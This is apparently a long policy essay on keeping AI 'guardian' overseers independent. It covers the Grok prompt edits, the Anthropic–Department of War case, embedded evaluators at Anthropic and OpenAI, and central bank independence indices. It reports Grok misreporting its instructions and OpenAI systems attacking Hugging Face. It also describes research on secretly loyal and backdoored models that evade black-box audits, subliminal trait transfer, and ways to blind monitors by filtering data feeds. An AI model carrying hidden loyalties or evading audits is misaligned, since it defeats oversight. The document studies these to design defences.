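
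### What happened to Grok

A few lines of prompt can greatly change how a chatbot behaves. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given a similar explanation in February. The company didn't name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports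 that Grok answered no when CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea. A guardian may give an equally unreliable account of its own instructions.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review. In early July a new line appeared in the published prompts, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI removed the line, but put most of the blame on a change to the surrounding software, which had been live for 16 hours. Readers of the published prompts could have spotted the new line, but probably not the software change, and they had no power to stop either.

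### An owner's decision or capture

A political edit to a chatbot is not always capture. In July 2025, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and a new version named low birth rates instead, The New York Times reported. But Grok has no public mandate for Musk to steer it away from, and its users, unlike the people a guardian protects, can switch to another system.

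Most updates to a guardian, such as making it faster or reducing its false alarms evenly, are routine maintenance and would raise no suspicion of capture. As with a replacement model, a change should raise suspicion when it mainly affects cases involving whoever asked for it. The developer should then have to justify the difference before the update takes effect.

### Shaping a model by buying it

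A government can influence how a model is trained by deciding which models it will buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It restricts agencies to buying language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favor. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

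Part of the order would suit a guardian well. It lets vendors show that they comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications and test results, mostly without having to hand over model weights. But the executive branch, which a guardian would most need to watch, decides what counts as neutral.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that AI companies learn to anticipate what a powerful regulator wants, so officials don't have to make improper demands. The executive branch awards the companies' government contracts, licenses chip exports and enforces antitrust law. It also runs every public body that can now test the models for hidden bias. The foundation wants Congress to set up its own evaluator, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office. That would help with bias toward the president but do little about bias toward the leaders of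 Congress. A guardian's governing body should at least write its own purchase terms instead of accepting the government's standard contract.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic refused terms set by the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), and the two are still in court. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote the existing laws.

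On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a law for national emergencies to compel it. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that, after delivery, Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, alter the deployed model, or shut it down. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use.

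On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of that court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and she struck down one of the designations and the wider bans. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law behind that designation defines risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it covers a supplier who manipulates a product to deny its use, even with noble intentions. He accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, and added that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and that Anthropic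 had enforced its restrictions openly.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in effect in the meantime.

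The two courts considered different periods. Lin asked what Anthropic could do to the Claude already on the department's computers, and the answer was nothing. Katsas asked about the Claude that would replace it. A guardian's governing body needs to ask both questions, and because models become outdated quickly, Katsas's will matter more each year. His question applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government had conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

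The government's side has a serious argument about accountability. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* holds that the people who set the terms of war should answer to voters, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology is a risk even if it means no harm. That position is reasonable for a weapon or an office assistant, but it would defeat the purpose of a guardian, because the customer could remove any limits it found inconvenient.

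The dispute also shows how much a developer can lose by refusing. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In the model of capture by threats, such a loss is the harm *h* that a truthful supervisor must be willing to suffer, and no plausible reward for honesty would make up for it. A developer with little other government business would be harder to threaten in this way and might be the better choice for a guardian that watches the executive.

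### Loyalties that nobody declared

The memo behind the designations warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found nothing in the record to explain how, but the general worry predates the dispute. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the public while covertly advancing the interests of one person or group. It identifies the leaders of AI companies as the greatest risk. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. No other human would need to know, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors.

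This scenario assumes AI much more capable than the models of early 2025, and no one has found such a loyalty in a real product. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. It also recommends security that holds even against a company's senior executives, which few companies are set up to provide.

A later report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, summarized by the Foundation for American Innovation, distinguishes secret loyalties from two simpler problems: a general ideological slant, and a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it meets one particular trigger. A secretly loyal model would look for chances to help whoever it is loyal to, so testers can't count on finding a single trigger. Retraining may not help either, since simple attempts to remove a backdoor failed in a 2024 experiment.

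### How well auditors can find them

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. The aim was to get high scores from the scoring models used in AI training, even by exploiting their supposed mistakes. One supposed mistake was scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes that didn't need it. The teams had three days and knew that something might be wrong, but not what. Three teams could study the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. With so few teams, the experiment can't show how much each kind of access contributed, though searching the training data clearly helped.

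Newer work is less encouraging about relying on questioning alone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made three small open models secretly loyal to one politician. In conversations designed to bring the loyalty out, the models encouraged extreme acts in the politician's favor about 70% of the time, but they almost never did so for other politicians or in other circumstances.

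The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models. None exposed the loyalty when they left out the politician's name, even if the questions drew on knowledge of the circumstances that triggered it. When they used the name, the best method exposed it in 17% of attempts on one model, and many combinations of method and model still failed. An automated auditor also failed without the name. With full information it saw loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of its runs, but one of the ordinary models used for comparison gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An AI monitor that read the training data worked better, picking out harmful examples even when they were rare, although it then flagged more harmless ones too.

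Lamerton and Roger tested only methods that treat the model as a closed box, so inspecting the weights might work better. Their results suggest one easy precaution, which is to test by name for loyalty to each person who would want it. For a guardian, that list is fairly short, mainly its sponsors and the officials it watches. If a question about the right person exposes the loyalty 10% of the time, thirty independent attempts have a 96% chance of exposing it. But questions naming the right person did not expose the best-hidden loyalties in the study.

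### Traits that pass between models

Reading the training data can also fail to reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

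The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that tended to give harmful advice, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations from its lists. The second model still gave disturbing answers to about 10% of harmless questions, while comparison models almost never did. Traits usually passed this way only if both models came from the same base model or closely matched ones.

This matters because developers often use one model to write practice material for another. If Lab A builds two guardians and another of its models writes the practice cases for both, that model's bias could spread to both guardians even though every case looks innocent. Auditors therefore need to know which model wrote each case so they can test that model too. A guardian with a different base model would probably not pick up the hidden part of the bias, but it could still learn any bias visible in the text.

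### Testing the safeguards

Publishing the specification is the easiest safeguard. Outsiders can then compare it with the guardian's behavior and see if anyone weakens the mandate by editing the text. But someone could still change the training without changing the text. The events of July 2025 at xAI also suggest that changes need to be published before they take effect. Two weeks' notice of any new specification or system prompt would give other people time to object.

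A signed change log covers what a specification misses. For each version, the developer would record a fingerprint of the weights, prompt and tool settings, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The people responsible would sign the entry. Each entry would also include the previous entry's fingerprint, so nobody could delete an earlier entry unnoticed. At xAI, such a log could have identified whoever edited the prompt at 3:15 a.m.

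A log only records a harmful change after someone has made it, and employees can bypass a review process, as one did at xAI in May 2025. The guardian's computers should therefore refuse to load any file without the required signatures. A dishonest host could still report the right fingerprint while running a different model, so the governing body also has to rerun sample cases on other computers.

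The next safeguard is to require several signatures for each update. For example, the guardian's own governing body and two of the other four might have to approve it. No one, including the developer's chief executive, could then change the guardian alone. In an emergency, one signature could be enough to restore an earlier approved version, but never to install a new one.

Extra signatures help only if the signers check different things. Suppose a careful test has a 30% chance of finding a hidden fault. Three signers who each run an independent test have a 66% chance of finding it. If all three rely on the developer's report, the chance stays at 30%. If all three only question the model, without knowing whom it might favor, the study of the loyal politician's models suggests their combined chance could be close to zero.

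Access to the training records is therefore more valuable than another signature. Auditors from a rival laboratory have the skill to read the records and a commercial reason to find fault. They could also repeat the fine-tuning from the recorded data and check whether they get nearly the same model, which would reveal missing or false records. Repeating a base model's training would be far too expensive, so auditors have to take its early history partly on trust. Rivals may exaggerate what they find, or agree to go easy on each other. An auditor with no model to sell should therefore check a sample of the rivals' work, and the developer should be able to answer the rivals' charges in public.

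Separate base models limit the damage if the other safeguards fail. They stop one laboratory's hidden fault from reaching a majority of guardians, and they block most of the transfer that Cloud and colleagues found. They don't make the guardians fully independent, because every laboratory trains its models on much of the same internet data. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that surprisingly few tainted documents can plant a backdoor, and several laboratories might collect the same ones.

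### One update, step by step

In the plan with five appointers, parliament appoints the body that governs guardian 2, and Lab A supplies the guardian's model. Suppose guardian 2 raises too many false alarms about troop movements inside the country, and Lab A proposes fine-tuning the model to correct this.

The mandate already covers troop movements, so the specification stays the same and the public sees nothing new. Lab A logs the training files and the new fingerprint. Auditors from Lab B read the 20,000 training examples, find no sign of a hidden loyalty, and repeat the fine-tuning with the same result. In tests, false alarms fall from 5% to 3%. The new version catches 355 of 400 dangerous cases, down from 360 for the old one. The governing body and two others sign.

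Everyone has followed the rules, but the update is still bad. Army officers labeled the training examples because they know the most about troop movements, and they marked every exercise near the capital as harmless. Only 10 of the 400 dangerous test cases involved troops near the capital. The new version catches four of those, down from nine. That accounts for the entire drop in cases caught, from 360 to 355, which most readers of the test report would attribute to chance.

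The officers may have meant no harm, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard this might not even be capture, but a general planning a coup would still benefit. The log should record who labeled each example, and people whom the guardian watches should never be the only ones labeling cases about themselves. The rival auditors should also write new test cases after Lab A has sealed the new weights, with many cases for each party that might gain from the change. If they tested a hundred cases about troops near the capital, they would easily notice a fall from 90 catches to 40.

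The mistake could also spread, because Lab A also supplies guardian 1 and would probably offer it the same update. If both guardians accept, a general who wants to move troops on the capital may need to capture only one of the other three, since two of the five would already tend to miss the danger. The governing bodies could agree to wait at least 90 days between giving the same update to two guardians from one laboratory. During that time, the old and new versions would judge the same troop movements, and people could investigate every case where they disagreed.

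## What a guardian may see and publish

The army officers in the last example weakened a guardian by mislabeling its training cases. They could have done as much damage with less effort by leaving some troop movements out of the database it reads. Auditors would have found nothing wrong with the model, and neither a secure budget nor a well-chosen governing body would have helped.

An overseer needs four separate rights: to obtain information, to decide which questions to ask, to publish what it finds, and to take findings to someone with the power to act on them. Losing one can make the others useless. For example, the right to publish is of little use to an overseer that reads only what a company hands over, because it will publish the company's version of events.

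Suppose an AI company runs twenty independent tests on a new model, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of failing each one. If the model is dangerous, an evaluator who sees all twenty results has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. With five results picked at random, the chance is 67%. If the company picks the five, the chance is close to zero, because a dangerous model will almost certainly pass at least five of the tests, and the company can show only those. The evaluator's report would then be worthless, even if the evaluator is honest, skilled and well paid.

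### METR at Anthropic

The closest existing equivalent to AI guardians is the human evaluators of AI companies. Until recently, they mostly tested models and saw little of the companies themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and the final candidates for launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. They add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

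In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

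METR's first big assessment under these terms came out on November 5. It took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

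Even so, access to private documents gave the public new information. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two and a higher true figure was considered plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That opinion became public almost four months after July 15, which is too late for an overseer that is supposed to block things.

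Redactions make an evaluator's judgment hard to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Otherwise, nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name. Six weeks later, METR published a report that fell well short of this standard.

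A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter on December 4, the company refused to give the committee the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, conceded that withholding the text makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Redaction mattered less earlier in the year, when METR studied the risk of misaligned AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, since methods that speed up research are valuable to competitors. An AI guardian would often have to judge secrets of that kind, or military ones.

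METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions was valuable in itself. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that an evaluator has found something alarming. They expect the company to redact an alarming finding 90% of the time, and to redact something harmless from 30% of clean reports. If the evaluator can't mention redactions, readers who see nothing alarming in the report should still think there is an 18% chance that an alarming finding was redacted. If it can, that chance is 43% when the evaluator discloses a redaction and zero when there was none, which gives the company a reason to redact less.

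Amodei's comparison with banking is only partly apt. US bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and the bank can't edit their findings or send the examiners away. Their reports are confidential, but they don't need publicity because their agency can order the bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it depends on publicity, and Anthropic can remove the evidence from what METR publishes.

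Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point is the strongest, because a company that invites an evaluator in can stop inviting it. METR's record counts against the charge of closeness, though. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence.

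### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI followed with a program, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that gives Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce narrower access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. The nonprofit Transluce likewise writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

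Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. It can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and look through selected tests and records. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, after screening them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

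The four assessors differ most in their freedom to set the scope of their work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that apply an outsider's methods. Transluce's work is mainly the first kind, though it may use some of its own tools. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

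OpenAI chose all of these subjects. An assessor who can ask anything about one training run still can't ask about the next one, which is where an executive would put anything they wanted to hide.

Under its agreement, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is the limit on publication that would worry a guardian's designer most, because anyone inside a company who wanted to use AI to seize power would probably use a model the public had never seen.

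Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with OpenAI by a team of six. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to drop a finding for being unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

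Employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can contact Apollo's team, but the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

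Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside assessors. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, deny that they were the source of a press leak and warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work with outsiders. This is one side of a dispute, but even if the firings were justified, fear would limit what an assessor learns.

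OpenAI has given assessors better means of escalating disagreements than of conducting interviews. Transluce can take a disagreement to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants OpenAI held to its nonprofit mission. The campaign doubts that the nonprofit now supervises the company independently enough. The committee also belongs to the organization under assessment, and Transluce has no equivalent right to give its unredacted findings to a court or a legislature.

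### The government institutes

Government evaluators owe their jobs to ministers rather than to the companies they test, and ministers can change what they look for. The United States and Britain both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, then renamed them and changed their priorities in 2025 without needing new laws. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to act as industry's main contact in government for testing, to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to resist burdensome regulation abroad.

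On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a presidential order in June asked developers for a month's early access, down from 90 days in a draft. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, longer than the order's month, though it was studying a company and not a single model.

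The public can't easily judge how the government uses its month. In a September 9 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the president to release the still-confidential framework for the reviews. Britain's institute, UK AISI, has explained its general approach to testing and published some results, but it withholds proprietary and security-sensitive details.

| Evaluator | Who chose it | What it sees | Who can redact or delay | Who can end the arrangement |
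|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff, much as an employee would | Anthropic can redact confidential information but can't veto a report | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, tests and training records, different for each assessor | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Fixed-term pilots end on schedule, and OpenAI decides whether to extend them |
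| CAISI | US government | Models before release, if the developer agrees | The government decides what to publish | A developer can withdraw, and the commerce secretary can change the mission |
| UK AISI | British government | Models before release, if the developer agrees | The institute decides, but withholds companies' secrets | A developer can withdraw, and ministers can change the mission |

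In every row, the overseen company can end the arrangement by no longer cooperating. Doing so would bring bad publicity, most of all when the public is already following AI risk, as it has been since September. A guardian needs access that continues after the public loses interest.

### What "independent" has to mean

On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord in which leading AI companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Internal teams are to deal with the risks identified, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with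 assessments of very different quality.

Desai recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from both, but her complaint is valid even without the remedy she proposes. Under the accord, both METR's public report on Anthropic and the work Goodfire did for OpenAI's own researchers could count as outside evaluation, though only METR's report was meant mainly to inform the public.

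Evaluators have tried to supply the missing standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published its minimum operating conditions, AEF-1, on December 4, 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes them as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. In a letter of September 18, 2026, signed by more than 200 people, the forum called on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators, and it set out minimum conditions for doing so. The forum can't compel anyone to meet its conditions, and its members stand to get the evaluation work, but a common checklist makes a bad agreement easier to spot. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI, so readers can compare them with another evaluator's.

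A law could go further. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft whose sponsors include Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has a section on CAISI and a subtitle that combines transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. These belong together because verifiers often depend on employees to tell them where to look. Writing CAISI into law would also make it harder for a minister to change its mission by announcement. For verification to mean much, a final act would have to settle who can appoint and dismiss the verifier and who can redact its report.

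The draft is dated June 2, the day of the presidential order. It left the committee's name blank, so nobody had formally introduced it by then. Its bipartisan support has limits. Weeks earlier, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, had declined to co-sponsor Obernolte's forthcoming AI bill, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

### What a guardian is connected to

A small team can manage about fifteen interviews in eleven weeks alongside its other work. A model with enough computing power could read every message, code change and training log in a company on the day it was written, so the shortage of staff that Gyges describes would matter much less.

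A model sees only what someone has connected it to, whereas a person who works in an office also overhears arguments, notices a locked room and gets calls from worried colleagues. A guardian that reads 95% of a company's systems doesn't have a 95% chance of catching a plot, because the plotters will use the other 5%. The governing body therefore needs an inventory of the company's systems that the company didn't write. If electricity bills and chip purchases imply that the company used 100 million hours of chip time last month, and the logs the guardian reads account for only 92 million, someone should look for the other 8 million.

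A captor could also leave a system connected to the guardian but filter the records it sends. The governing body can test for this by planting fake records of suspicious activity and checking that they reach the guardian. Even if someone removes only a tenth of such records, a few dozen fakes will probably reveal the filtering. The fakes have to fool whoever runs the data feed, or that person will let them through and remove the real ones.

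Whoever runs a guardian's data feed is in effect another sponsor, so no feed should supply more than two of the five guardians. Two might read the company's logs, two might read the cloud provider's, and the fifth might rely on suppliers and staff. Each would see less than if it read everything, so a guardian that objects would have to share the records behind its objection with the other four.

Guardians should copy Transluce's practice of reporting refused requests. Each could publish a weekly list of the kinds of system it can read and the requests it has made for more access. If the list of systems got shorter, the public would know that the guardian had lost access before anyone discovered what it had missed. The overseen party could object to a request, but the governing body would decide. If the governing body hadn't decided within three days, access would begin.

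Redactions also need a referee, such as a judge or a panel with security clearance. The company would propose cuts and give reasons, and the full text would come out unless the referee accepted them within 14 days. The guardian would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete text as soon as it finished writing, so that no one could pass off a softened report as the original.

A model might keep secrets better than people can. METR's staff can't forget what they learned at Anthropic, so each extra person who sees the evidence adds to the risk of a leak. A temporary copy of a guardian could read the secret files and answer a few questions, and its operator could then delete the copy along with its memory of the files. Anthropic could have let the parliamentary committee question such a copy about the redacted evidence. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most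 about a million possibilities, which could be enough to reveal a single sensitive number but not a whole training method. The committee would still need proof that nobody had altered the copy, which signed fingerprints and repeat tests on other computers are meant to provide.

Human evaluators, such as METR's staff, can walk out and tell the press why, but a guardian shouldn't contact journalists on its own initiative, because a guardian that did so would itself be a danger. The guardian's charter has to name the people who receive its alarms, including at least one outside the organization it watches. If the first recipient hasn't acknowledged an alarm within a day, the alarm should go to the next, and eventually to the other four governing bodies.

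Employees need a way to reach the guardian too. If their messages pass through the company's own systems, managers can see who sent them, so the best-informed employees will report little. The governing body should run the channel itself, on computers the company can't inspect.

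## Whether formal independence works, and how it is measured

A guardian's charter could contain every protection described so far and still leave the guardian under a sponsor's control. In the 1980s, Argentine law gave the central bank governor a four-year term and allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy. But governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed. From 1950 to 1989, they stayed in office for about a year on average. Argentine prices roughly quadrupled every year in the 1980s.

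In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) tried to measure central bank independence both in law and in practice, in up to 72 countries over four decades. Most later work on central bank independence builds on their index or criticizes it.

### Scoring a central bank

The index covers 16 legal provisions in four groups. Each provision gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most independent, and the groups carry different weights. The table shows the calculation for West Germany's central bank, which had the highest total in the 1980s.

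| Group | Weight | What earns a high score | West Germany's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | A long term, with little government say over appointment or dismissal | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Monetary policy | 0.15 | The bank sets it and has the last word in a dispute | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices come first | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | Little or none, on strict terms | 0.61 | 0.31 |

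(The unrounded points add up to 0.69.)

West Germany's 0.69 for the governor is the average of four scores: 1 for a term of more than eight years, 0.75 for sharing the appointment among several bodies, 1 because the law did not provide for dismissal, and 0 because nothing stopped the governor from holding another government post. Argentina's bank, scored the same way, got 0.40, above the median.

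An independence score depends a good deal on how the scorer reads the law. Cukierman and colleagues gave the US Federal Reserve 0 for dismissal, the score for a bank whose head the executive can dismiss unconditionally. The law protects the Federal Reserve's governors from removal without cause, but it doesn't clearly protect the chair's position as chair, which may explain the zero. If the US had scored 0.83 for dismissal, as Argentina did, its total would have risen from 0.48 to 0.52, above Denmark's.

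The weights are also a matter of judgment. Cukierman and colleagues chose the ones they found most plausible, and got similar results with equal weights. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (2024), an International Monetary Fund paper, instead bases its weights on a survey of 87 people, mostly central bank governors and their chief lawyers, who know the subject well but also benefit from a high score. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop used a statistical model for 175 regulators. The model treats independence as a hidden quantity and uses the way legal provisions occur together to estimate how much each one reveals about it.

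Other researchers have extended the central bank scores to more than 150 countries and dated each reform, in some cases back to the 1920s. Economists can therefore compare a country before and after its law changed, which is more convincing than comparing different countries, such as Germany and Argentina.

Actual independence is harder to score. It is usually estimated from turnover, the average number of times per year that the central bank governor changes. Cukierman and colleagues thought turnover above about 0.2 to 0.25 was a warning sign, because governors then leave at least as often as governments do. Argentina's figure was 0.93. Legal term length explained very little of the variation in turnover. Low turnover is weak evidence of independence, because an obedient governor can also stay for decades. Iceland had the lowest turnover of any industrial country in the sample and the highest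 inflation.

### Central banks and inflation

In industrial countries, stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that a country with Belgium's independence score of 0.17 could expect inflation of about 7.5% in the 1980s, and one with West Germany's score about 4%. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference, but turnover of central bank governors did. For a country with inflation of 11%, replacing the governor every two years instead of every five was associated with a rise to about 23%.

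In industrial countries, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect of the law. The rules on the governor, monetary policy and objectives had no significant additional effect. This may be a reason for a guardian's charter to rely more on narrow prohibitions that outsiders can check, such as a ban on any one party changing the model alone, than on general promises of independence.

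None of this proves that independence lowers inflation. High turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, but high inflation also predicted higher turnover, and Cukierman and colleagues concluded that each contributes to the other. Independence also isn't always necessary for low inflation. Japan's central bank scored only 0.18 for independence, but inflation averaged 3% in the 1980s because the finance ministry that influenced the bank strongly opposed inflation.

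In the best-known study, published in 1993, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain. Growth and unemployment were no worse where banks were independent. But 16 countries can differ in many other ways. Adam Posen argued that a powerful financial industry, which dislikes inflation, produces both low inflation and an independent bank. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they accounted for other differences, such as openness to trade.

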